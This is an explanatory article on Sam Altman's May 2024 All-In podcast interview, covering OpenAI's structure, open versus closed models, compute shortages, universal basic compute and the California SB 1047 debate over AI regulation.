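# Chamath Palihapitiya and the All-In interview with Sam Altman, May 2024

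## The episode, the people in it and the state of OpenAI in May 2024

*In conversation with Sam Altman*, a 103-minute episode of the All-In podcast, came out on 10 May 2024. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The four hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, questioned him for a little over an hour about OpenAI's models, the regulation of AI, and the five days in November 2023 in which he lost his job and got it back. After he left the call, the hosts compared impressions for about five minutes, then spent the last half hour on campus protests, an Apple advertisement and a new Google model that predicts the structure of proteins.

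The episode was recorded a day or two before its release. Altman said OpenAI had put out the Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave, "yesterday", and OpenAI published it on 8 May. As he left, he offered to come back after an upcoming product launch, when he could speak more directly. That launch followed three days after the episode, and its timing probably explains some of his vagueness about coming products.

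### The guest and the hosts

Calacanis opened by explaining how he knew Altman. They had met almost twenty years earlier, when Altman was building Loopt, a phone app for sharing one's location. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital had backed both men, and both belonged to its first class of "scouts", outsiders who invest a little of the firm's money in start-ups they come across. Altman put his share into the payments company Stripe, and Calacanis put his into Uber. Calacanis said the scouts' fund turned a few million dollars into more than 200 million. Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups, from 2014 to 2019, and then went to OpenAI full time.

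All four hosts are technology investors. They started the podcast in March 2020 and advertise it as "insider takes on business, technology, and society". Palihapitiya grew up in Canada after his family left Sri Lanka, trained as an electrical engineer, and ran the effort to expand Facebook's user base before leaving in 2011 to found the investment firm Social Capital. Social Capital had invested in Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and in January 2024 he had announced 8090, a business that uses AI tools to rebuild expensive corporate software at a much lower price. Both businesses do better when many companies supply capable models cheaply, so he had a financial interest in Altman's answers, though that is no reason to dismiss his questions.

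Calacanis is an entrepreneur and angel investor who puts his own money into very young companies. Sacks, a former PayPal executive, is a partner at the venture firm Craft Ventures. Friedberg runs The Production Board, a holding company for businesses in food, agriculture and the life sciences, which helps explain why he kept returning to proteins and chemistry. Less than four weeks after the episode, Sacks and Palihapitiya held a fundraiser for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Sacks now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

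Palihapitiya and Calacanis had both played poker with Altman, and the conversation sounded like one between acquaintances. It ended with talk of an old poker hand and an invitation back to the game. Calacanis told Altman that OpenAI had been the most thoughtful of the AI companies about training data. He also asked some of the interview's most pointed questions, about lobbying and Altman's private deals.

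The hosts were also friends with Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's eleven co-founders, who had sued the company and Altman in February 2024. He accused them of breaking the founding agreement by putting profit first. (A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.) Musk had spoken at both of the hosts' earlier annual conferences, and later in this episode Calacanis announced that "our guy Elon Musk" would appear at the third.

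None of the hosts asked Altman about Musk's lawsuit. After Altman left, Calacanis told listeners that the hosts do not show guests the questions beforehand or let them edit the transcript, and that "nothing is out of bounds". He said they had skipped the lawsuit because Altman would not have been able to comment on it. Sacks added that time was short and that other people had already asked Altman about it hundreds of times. These explanations are only half convincing, because Calacanis did bring up another lawsuit, the New York Times's case against OpenAI over training data. He promised to be gentle, asked about training data anyway, and got a long answer. He could have handled Musk's complaint the same way, and he came close to its substance when he asked why OpenAI had moved from openness to secrecy.

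### OpenAI at the time

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the research would require huge sums, so they set up a subsidiary that could accept investment. Fortune (2023) described its unusual form, a company with capped profits that stayed a division of the nonprofit so that investors would not have an unlimited profit motive. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary from the start. So in May 2024 the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission, and investors could not vote them out.

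Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Calacanis said it had invested 10 billion dollars in January 2023 alone. Crouse (2023), in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*, put Microsoft's stake in the for-profit arm at 49 percent and reported that it was about to receive a non-voting observer seat on the board. Microsoft had no representative on the board before then.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and five days after his dismissal he returned to his post under a largely new board. He had no seat on the board until 8 March 2024, when he rejoined it along with three new directors, bringing it to seven members (OpenAI, 2024). Of the directors who had removed him, only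 Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, remained.

OpenAI has since changed the arrangement that Altman discussed with the hosts. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Its owners now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of them and appoints the company's directors.

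OpenAI's business was young and growing very fast. It had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Calacanis cited reports of 100 million users within two months and of sales running at $2 billion a year. People could use a basic version for free, but only paying customers could use GPT-4, the company's strongest family of models. Altman told the hosts that this made him sad.

### Open models, closed models and compute

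A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model on suitable machines, alter it with further training, and remove restrictions that its maker built in.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3, released three weeks before the episode, was the example people had in mind. The maker cannot recall such a model or see what people do with it. The weights of a closed model, such as GPT-4, stay on the maker's computers, and customers send in requests and get back answers. The maker can therefore charge for each request, refuse some of them, and change or withdraw the model. The hosts and Altman mostly called open-weight models "open source", a term for software whose code anyone may read and reuse. The term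 fits these models only loosely, because the download does not include the data or the procedure that produced the weights.

Both kinds need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train a model and to generate each answer. Nvidia supplied most of the chips in 2024, and the large AI companies wanted more than it could deliver. Compute therefore limited how good a model a company could train and how many people it could serve for free.

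### Who asked what

The table gives the main questions in order, with the minute at which each begins.

| Minute | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sacks | When GPT-5 would come out |
| 5 | Palihapitiya | Cost and speed; why OpenAI keeps its models closed |
| 8 | Sacks | How to stay ahead of open models |
| 9 | Calacanis | Why OpenAI went from open to closed |
| 11 | Palihapitiya | Whether models will converge and the contest move to data |
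| 13 | Palihapitiya | The supply of chips and energy |
| 21 | Palihapitiya | What assistants will do to apps such as Uber |
| 27 | Friedberg | One general model or many specialised ones |
| 33 | Calacanis | The rights of artists |
| 42 | Palihapitiya | What "regulate AI" means |
| 42 | Friedberg | California's proposed laws |
| 43 | Calacanis | Regulatory capture: rules that end up protecting big companies |
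| 45 | Friedberg | Government audits of code and weights |
| 47 | Palihapitiya | Llama Guard, Meta's separate safety filter for Llama |
| 49 | Calacanis | Jobs and a basic income |
| 52 | Palihapitiya | The firing |
| 55 | Sacks | The nonprofit board |
| 58 | Palihapitiya | Why Altman holds no equity in OpenAI |
| 60 | Calacanis | Altman's outside deals |
| 62 | Palihapitiya | How OpenAI organises its work |

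Palihapitiya opened the discussions of regulation and of Altman's firing, introducing the second as "the gossip part." Calacanis, not Palihapitiya, charged that OpenAI stood to gain from regulation and suggested that the old board had distrusted Altman's deals. Friedberg argued against government audits.

These attributions need some care because both available transcripts of All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman* were made by software. The transcript from the transcription service Swell AI numbers the speakers but doesn't name them. They can be identified only where the hosts address one another, as when Calacanis asks Palihapitiya for his main takeaway and speaker 4 replies. The other transcript, made with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, has no speaker labels but has cleaner wording. For example, where Altman praises a plan for an AI tutor, Whisper has a "Montessori level" reinvention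 of learning and Swell AI has a "monastery level" one.

Swell AI's speaker labels also contain errors where people talk over each other. At minute 42, the text labelled as Palihapitiya's begins with the last words of a sentence by Calacanis about Disney and continues into the question about what "regulate AI" means. Palihapitiya probably did ask that question, because a few minutes later Sacks gives way to him because he "had a follow up".

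### Assistants, apps and artists

Sacks asked what AI on every phone might make possible, and Altman described an assistant that is always on and knows as much as possible about its user's life. It could be an alter ego that answers the user's email without mentioning it, or it could be separate from the user, like a very good senior employee who will object and sometimes decline. He preferred the second. Palihapitiya asked what would happen to companies like Uber, Instacart and DoorDash, which do not want to merely supply services through someone else's assistant. Altman hoped for a world equally usable by people and AIs, in which he could watch the assistant click through the DoorDash app and correct it. He expected screens to survive because he can learn more from a glance at Uber's map and prices than from listening to a voice for the same time. Palihapitiya thought people would choose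 voice once it worked well enough, because it is less trouble. On artists' rights, Altman put learning mathematics from the internet at one end of a scale and producing work in a named artist's style at the other. He argued that a request for a song in the style of Taylor Swift raises a problem even if the model never trained on her songs. He therefore expected the dispute to move from training data to what a model does on request, and to whether the artist has agreed and gets paid. Friedberg objected that human musicians also learn from everything they hear. Altman agreed about learning but said a prompt naming the artist was different. OpenAI had stayed out of music partly for this reason. He had asked musicians about a model trained only on the work of 10,000 musicians who had been paid, and they could find no objection in principle but still disliked it.

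Palihapitiya's point about apps raised the question of who profits if an assistant stands between a company and its customers. Altman didn't answer it, and talked about what would be pleasant to use. DoorDash might reasonably care more about who controls the relationship with the customer.

Friedberg spent about six minutes of the interview on how models work. He asked whether one general system would take over tasks such as predicting protein structures, for which researchers then built separate models from scratch, and whether the start-ups doing so were doomed. Altman answered that the missing piece was "models that can do reasoning", which one could then connect to chemistry simulators and other special tools. He suspected that reasoning would carry over from one field to another, and called this an intuition and a hope. His only evidence was one experience with ChatGPT. While ill, he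 had asked it about his symptoms and pasted in a research paper on a point it was unsure of, and it revised its answer without retraining.

Palihapitiya understood the interview differently. In the recap he told the others that reasoning would come from a "mixture of experts", many small systems that each contribute to a decision, as when a person judges whether to cross the street. Engineers use that term for a single network that sends each input to a few of its own parts. Altman had also leaned towards something else, one general reasoner with tools attached. Later developments fit Altman's hunch better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and the method improved results in mathematics, programming and science. Scientists still build specialised models, as Altman had said they would need to.

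## Open models, free access and the supply of computing power

### Why OpenAI keeps its models closed

Five minutes into the interview, Palihapitiya asked how OpenAI would make its models cheaper and faster, why it kept them closed, and where Altman expected open and closed models to go over the next couple of years. His example was Devin, a coding agent demonstrated that spring by the start-up Cognition. A coding agent is a program that gives a language model a task, lets it write and run code, and feeds the results back to it until the task is done. Palihapitiya said "some kid" had soon published a free copy, OpenDevin, that was almost as good.

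OpenDevin was a weaker example than Palihapitiya made it sound. The volunteers who wrote it had copied the program around the model, but it still needed a model to run, and users could connect it to paid, closed ones such as GPT-4. It showed that outsiders could quickly reproduce an application built on a model, but it was little evidence about whether they could reproduce the model itself.

Altman was confident that cost and delay would fall "really dramatically", though he would not say when. He saw "great roles for both" open and closed models. He said OpenAI had released some open models and would release more, but had its own strategy for pursuing its mission. He personally wanted an open model "as good as it can be that runs on my phone". When Calacanis asked whether OpenAI would make one, Altman said he didn't know but was sure someone would.

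Sacks then said that many people had concluded from Llama 3 that Meta had caught up with GPT-4, or nearly, and asked how OpenAI would stay ahead. Altman replied that OpenAI was building a "useful intelligence layer", of which the model was one part, rather than trying to make the "smartest set of weights". He began to say "I think" OpenAI would stay well ahead of the rest of the world, then changed it to "I hope". Like any business, he said, the company would need a great product, reasons for customers to stay and a good price.

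This is a sensible plan for a company whose rivals have good models, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI doesn't publish its weights. If most of the value were in the product, the company would lose less by publishing them. The obvious explanation is that anyone who had the weights could sell access to the same model without having paid to train it, and OpenAI needed the income to train the next one. Palihapitiya had asked about "the business decision", but Altman never described one.

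### Danger, profit and free access

Calacanis put it more bluntly, saying that OpenAI's founders had called AI too important for any one company to own, and that the company had later called it too dangerous for everyone to see. He asked whether the danger was the real reason for the change or whether it was a "capitalistic move".

Altman said that few people in October 2022 thought AI would matter much, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT partly to show them it would. He described publishing weights as one way to put the technology in people's hands, and a free service without advertisements as another. He added that OpenAI was "fumbling" its way through and would probably change strategy many more times. He neither confirmed nor denied that danger had led OpenAI to become less open. OpenAI had been clearer in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which gave both competition and safety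 as reasons for withholding details of how the company built the model.

A free service is also a poor substitute for open weights for people worried about control, because OpenAI can change the terms. It did so in early 2026, when it began testing advertisements on free users in the United States. But for people who only want an answer, the free service is far more useful than a huge file of weights that needs expensive hardware to run.

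Altman had said earlier that GPT-4 was too expensive to offer to free users. Three days after the episode, OpenAI launched GPT-4o and began offering it to free users, with usage limits. It cost software developers half as much as the previous version and answered about twice as fast. Altman almost certainly knew this was coming, so it is weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster, but OpenAI did deliver what he said it wanted.

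Altman's forecast about GPT-5, however, was wrong. When Sacks asked when it would arrive, Altman said he didn't know whether OpenAI would even use that name. He expected to move from numbered versions to one system that improved fairly continuously, which he thought would be easier for society to adapt to. OpenAI released GPT-5 under that name in August 2025, and many users found it colder than GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2025), Altman admitted that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", and he brought the old model back. The complaints do support his view that gradual change is easier to adapt to.

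Altman's position on open models also changed. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, he wrote in a public question-and-answer session that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's top priority. That August OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. It had postponed them that summer to run more safety tests, on the grounds that it could never take the weights back, so safety concerns did play some part in its decisions about openness. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), presented to students at Harvard, includes a timeline of key open-weight models since 2023 in which the gpt-oss models are OpenAI's only entry.

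The gpt-oss models suit laptops better than phones. The smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones have. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (late 2026) described OpenAI's largest open model running well on a MacBook with 128 gigabytes. Small models do run on phones, but Altman had asked for one "as good as it can be", a standard that is hard to test. Palihapitiya had wondered whether a phone-sized model might allow a device much cheaper than an iPhone. Altman thought not, because nearly everyone already pays for a phone and few people want to carry a second device. He thought a new device would have to offer a really different way of using a computer, and that voice might be a hint of one.

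### Palihapitiya's convergence thesis

At minute 11 Palihapitiya asked to "replay something" to check he had heard it right, and then set out a theory that Altman had not stated. Four or five well-funded companies (OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and "maybe one startup") would train on the open web. Because they would all use the same data, their models would approach the same accuracy. After that, a company could outperform its rivals only with data they couldn't get, so value would shift to private data and the companies would race to acquire it.

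The theory holds only if public data limits how good models can get and more data is the only way past that limit. Altman "definitely" didn't expect a race for data. He said that once models were smart enough, training should no longer depend on having more data, though data might still matter for making a model useful. He declined to predict much else, except that there would be "lots of very capable models" built in different ways and that people would prefer different ones, as they do with iPhones and Android phones.

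The reasoning models that followed support Altman's view on training. Their makers improved them largely by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires no private archive. But within two weeks of the episode, OpenAI also announced data deals with Reddit and with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal. Both deals let ChatGPT use the partner's material in its answers, so they fit Altman's exception for data that makes a model useful. They also fit Palihapitiya's view that private sources would become valuable.

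In the recap after Altman left, Palihapitiya said OpenAI would be one of "the four major companies that matter". Who would make the money remained unclear. His "interpretation" of Altman was that the models would be roughly the same and that customers would pay for the "scaffolding" around them, the software and services that turn a model into an app. He compared this with Amazon, which earns money by renting out computers that customers use to run free, open-source programs.

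Altman had said that there would be many good models and that OpenAI would have to make its money from a whole product. He hadn't named four companies or said the models would be equal; Palihapitiya inferred those points. Altman had hoped to stay "pretty far ahead", and people choose between iPhones and Android phones partly because they differ. The recap also left out private data, which had been central to Palihapitiya's own theory an hour earlier.

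The Amazon comparison also does not separate two ways of making money, renting out machines and writing software. Volunteers had copied Devin's software within weeks to make OpenDevin, which is a reason to doubt that the software will be the profitable part. Renting out machines looks safer, because a rival has to buy its own. Groq, in which Palihapitiya's firm had invested, was already running Llama 3 for customers on its own chips.

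*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The table gives the time from that day to the release of the open-weight model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind closed models |
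|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Llama 3.1 came out 71 days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. So Sacks was right that open models were close behind, and they have stayed close without catching up. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the projection because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When the day came, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. He also noted that the closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

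The best scores have kept rising, with open models a steady few months behind, whereas Palihapitiya described all models converging on a limit. How much the gap matters depends on the task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), judged that the best open models could do many of the coding tasks that had made Claude's developer, Anthropic, rich. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60 percent of the price.

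Even so, a lot of money has gone to the companies with the best closed models. Palihapitiya didn't mention Anthropic, though it could be his "one startup". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's sales were running at $30 billion a year by April 2026, against the $25 billion OpenAI had reported in February, but warned that the two companies calculate the figure differently. In August Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual rate above $65 billion. They also gave some support to Palihapitiya's Amazon comparison, reporting that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. That was twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March, though the dates differ and a token from an open model usually sells for less.

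Altman has since come closer to Palihapitiya's view. In a July 2026 podcast interview, he accepted that raw intelligence was becoming a commodity, according to 龙's Chinese-language report, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He expected OpenAI's lasting advantages to be the scale of its compute, its place in customers' work, a familiar brand and falling costs.

### The supply of compute

Palihapitiya next asked about the shortage of Nvidia's chips, and what had to change for compute to become cheaper and faster, with enough energy to run it.

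Altman started with better algorithms, then went through the supply chain for computing power. Factories must first make the processors. Nvidia designs its chips but pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, and a new factory takes years to build. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply the model's weights fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. Data centres then need permits, construction and wiring. Finally, they need electricity, which Altman called "a huge bottleneck". He thought the world would solve these problems because demand was so great. He considered a breakthrough in the basic technology of computing possible, but didn't count on one.

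Altman said that making a model of the same quality twice as efficient is like having twice as much compute. Suppose a company can get processors for 100,000 servers, memory for 80,000, buildings for 90,000 and electricity for 60,000. Electricity limits it to 60,000 servers, so buying more processors adds nothing. If each server produces 1,000 answers an hour, the total is 60 million. If engineers halve the computing that each answer needs, the same servers produce 120 million an hour.

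The equivalence holds only for the work that has become more efficient. If the company uses 40 percent of its servers to train new models, doubling the output of the other 60 percent is equivalent to adding 60 percent more compute, not 100. Rivals may also learn the same technique. Lower prices also attract more requests. If the price halves and customers want three times as many answers, demand rises to 180 million an hour and the company is 60 million short, although it had just enough capacity before. Altman made much the same point at Stanford in June 2026, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*. He said that people would use more electricity if it became ten times cheaper and that AI is no different, so he expected the shortage to last.

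This also explains why Altman's confidence about falling costs now looks right but incomplete. Each unit of work got much cheaper, but people found ways to use far more units. In October 2026 Altman recalled that a few years earlier it had been hard to get much benefit from spending more than a dollar of compute on a problem. OpenAI had since spent about $10 million on a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He bet that it could repeat the proof a year later for a hundredth of the cost. Huxiu published that interview in Chinese in *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). In June 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* (Morales, 2026) reported that businesses were complaining about their bills.

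Altman's list of bottlenecks has held up well. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that energy was the binding constraint (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). The same month, he told Stratechery that he would like TSMC to build more capacity, and that power, buildings, chips and paying customers all had to arrive at the same time (*Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI Buildout*). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in a later All-In episode that the company would still be short of compute in 2026, with "choke points everywhere".

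### Universal basic compute

Late in the interview, Altman touched on who would get computing power if it stayed scarce. Calacanis had asked him about jobs and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Altman had helped start a study of such payments in 2016, but he now wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the capacity of a future model, which he called GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research.

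The idea is attractive because people would own a share of the computing power the economy runs on, and what they owned would grow as the total grew. Cash has advantages that Altman didn't discuss. Someone who needed to pay rent would have to sell their share, and its price would fall if compute became plentiful. If most people sold, the richest buyers would still end up with the compute, though the sellers would have the money. Altman also didn't say whether OpenAI, its competitors or a government would supply the shares.

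Altman has since put more weight on making computing power abundant than on giving people shares of it. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* he pictured people buying intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water. He thought that in a shortage it would go to the rich or governments would have to ration it, which they would do badly, so it was best to "flood the market". But in the Huxiu interview he said that if one company can spend $10,000 on compute for a task and its competitor can spend $100,000, the result is obvious. He said how society should handle this was a big question.

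### The $7 trillion figure and OpenAI's spending

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's production of AI chips. Calacanis repeated the figure in his introduction and joked about it later. When a host asked where it came from, Altman said, "I genuinely don't" know. He disowned the number but not the ambition. The world needed far more AI infrastructure than it was planning to build, "with a different cost structure", and OpenAI was still working out its part. (Who would own such a venture is a question about OpenAI's governance.)

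In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That autumn the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman's reply included the word "Enough", according to *Sam Altman shuts down question*. He had told Stratechery that the spending was a "company scale bet" and that he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for it.

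The plans have since changed again. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a figure of roughly $600 billion for compute by 2030. A private presentation from July put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion, 43 percent more, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), although the two figures may not cover the same things. The presentation also projected that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but that the company would still spend $278 billion more than it took in over the period. Partners would finance much of the construction.

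These sums are far below $7 trillion, but that figure no longer looks absurd for the whole industry. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expected total AI investment to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. Patel argues that OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from each unit of compute than anyone else and so can outbid everyone else for it. If so, the market will have room for fewer companies than Palihapitiya's four.

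In July 2026 Altman said he had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets" (Podcast Alpha, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*). According to 龙, when OpenAI first approached cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers, nearly all of them called the plan crazy, and Microsoft was the first to agree to it. In early 2025 OpenAI still feared that revenue would lag behind its purchases, so it started consumer and media businesses that could use the spare chips. Altman said this fear now sounded ridiculous.

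A shortage of compute shows that people want more AI than companies can supply, but not that they will pay enough to cover what it costs. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, an investor in OpenAI, who said that the company's compute contracts depended on its rate of growth, though he was not worried. In November, Tangermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that the company was falling short in its fundraising. On 4 December, The Guardian reported that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets and had struggled to increase sales since September. The story, which Slashdot carried as *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), sent technology shares down.

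## Regulation: an international agency, state laws and the charge of regulatory capture

### What Altman wanted regulated

Palihapitiya introduced this part of the interview as "AI and the law" and asked Altman what people mean when they say "regulate AI". Friedberg also asked him about California's proposed laws. Altman said some people want to ban AI altogether, some want to forbid open-source models, and others want to require them. He was concerned about most of the California proposals he had seen and about the possibility of every state writing its own rules. He didn't say which proposals he meant or what he thought was wrong with them. The legislature was considering dozens of AI bills that spring, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the most disputed bill.

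Altman thought that frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, would be able to cause "significant global harm" fairly soon, not "decades and decades from now". He wanted an international agency to make sure that these systems went through reasonable safety testing. He later gave two examples of dangerous models, one that could keep improving itself (recursive self-improvement) and one that could design and release a biological weapon on its own. He wanted the tests to check whether a model was technically capable of such things, even if nobody planned to use it that way. He didn't think GPT-4 posed a "material threat" of this kind.

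Altman compared the agency to the global oversight of nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. The nuclear comparison is better, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons, while the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. But nuclear inspectors track a scarce physical material, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. An AI agency would probably have to watch chips and data centres, which are much harder to hide than weights. He didn't say why China, or the United States, would let the agency in.

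In May 2023, a year before the interview, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he feared AI could cause "significant harm" and suggested an agency to license large AI systems and hold them to set standards, GZERO Media reported. He said the agency should be able to revoke licences. Six days later he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In the All-In interview he talked about testing and didn't mention licences. He also didn't say what would happen to a model that failed, and the tests would be only advisory if the agency couldn't block its release.

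### The charge of regulatory capture

Calacanis objected that OpenAI could afford to lobby and "cozy up" to politicians, as Altman had been doing, while start-ups could not afford to deal with the resulting rules. He called this regulatory capture and mentioned a talk on it by the investor Bill Gurley. Altman replied that he would be fine with a rule that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or $100 billion, "or whatever". He didn't think this would burden start-ups.

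That threshold is very high. Suppose a $10 billion computer lasts four years and a company uses all of it for three months to train one model. Three months is a sixteenth of four years, so the run uses up $625 million of the computer's value. SB 1047, the California bill, eventually set a threshold of $100 million per training run, so Altman's lower figure works out to roughly six times the bill's threshold and his upper figure to roughly sixty times. The gap is somewhat larger than this, because the bill priced computing at market rental rates, which also cover electricity and the owner's profit.

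Altman's threshold also depends on the cost of the computer, while the bill's depends on the cost of the training run. By the same arithmetic, two weeks on the $10 billion computer cost $96 million, which would fall under Altman's agency but just below the bill's threshold. A year on a $2 billion computer costs $500 million, which is far above the bill's threshold but outside the agency's scope. A company could therefore avoid Altman's agency by training for longer on a smaller machine.

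The $100 million threshold was not yet in the bill when Altman spoke. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the version then current to 30 April, and the threshold first appears in the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Until then the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. As training methods improved, the second test would have covered cheaper and cheaper models. Calacanis therefore had more reason to worry about start-ups on the day of the interview than he would have had a month later. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a favourable review of a later version, Mowshowitz stressed that that version exempted developers who spent less than $100 million on training a model, or less than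 $10 million on adapting someone else's large one.

In 2026, the data centres that OpenAI uses in Texas, Anthropic in Indiana and xAI in Memphis probably each cost more than Altman's lower threshold of $10 billion, including chips. Google, Meta and Microsoft build on the same scale. At $100 billion for a single computer, the rule might cover no one. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are close behind the best closed ones, would almost certainly be exempt at either figure.

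This is a serious problem for a rule meant to catch dangerous capabilities. As Altman had pointed out, greater efficiency works like extra compute. If efficiency doubles every year, a capability that needs a $10 billion computer today will need a $2.5 billion one in two years, and the agency will no longer review it. DeepSeek has already shown that a low-cost model can be highly capable. It put the cost of computing for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at less than $6 million. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His objection applies more strongly to Altman's threshold than to the bill's.

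Altman did answer the part of the charge about costs, since a start-up that could afford a $10 billion computer could also afford a safety test. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would ask for a low threshold, whereas his would apply to OpenAI before almost anyone else. But the offer placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, because nobody had yet trained a model on a computer that expensive.

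Altman didn't answer the part about influence. The companies above the line would know far more about the tests than the agency's staff and would help write them. They could also press for tests that closed models pass easily and open-weight models can't, which would hurt the many start-ups that build on open models but never come near the line themselves. Altman conceded that capture had gone "super bad in other areas" and said that OpenAI had a duty to say what it believed was coming. That is a fair reason to speak up, but it doesn't limit the company's influence. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became a major donor to Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that wants one national AI policy in place of state laws.

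### Friedberg's objection and the text of SB 1047

Friedberg objected to the power that the California legislation and some federal proposals would give the government. He said it would audit a company's code and review its model's weights, and the company would need its "checkmark" before release. He feared something "almost like a dark ages type of era", and added that within 12 months none of the drafting would make sense. Altman agreed, and said he preferred an agency to detailed laws because even world experts couldn't write rules that would still be right 12 or 24 months later. He called some of the proposals "crazy", including auditing all of a company's source code and looking at its weights "one by one".

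SB 1047 contained no such provision. The table compares that spring's version of the bill with the version the legislature passed in August, which is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| | Spring 2024 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing; also large adaptations of such models |
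| Who judges the model's safety | The developer, who certifies it under penalty of perjury | The developer, who signs a yearly statement |
| What the state does | A new office reviews the developers' reports | The Attorney General can demand safety plans and audit reports, and can sue |
| Outside audits | None required by name | A private auditor every year from 2026 |
| Government approval before release | None | None |

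In the spring version, a developer could submit its certification up to 30 days after putting the model on the market, so it did not need permission first. The audit requirement was added later and kept changing. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed to start audits in 2028, and the final bill moved the start up to 2026. The auditor would check whether the company had complied with the law and followed its own safety plan, and could see confidential material where necessary.

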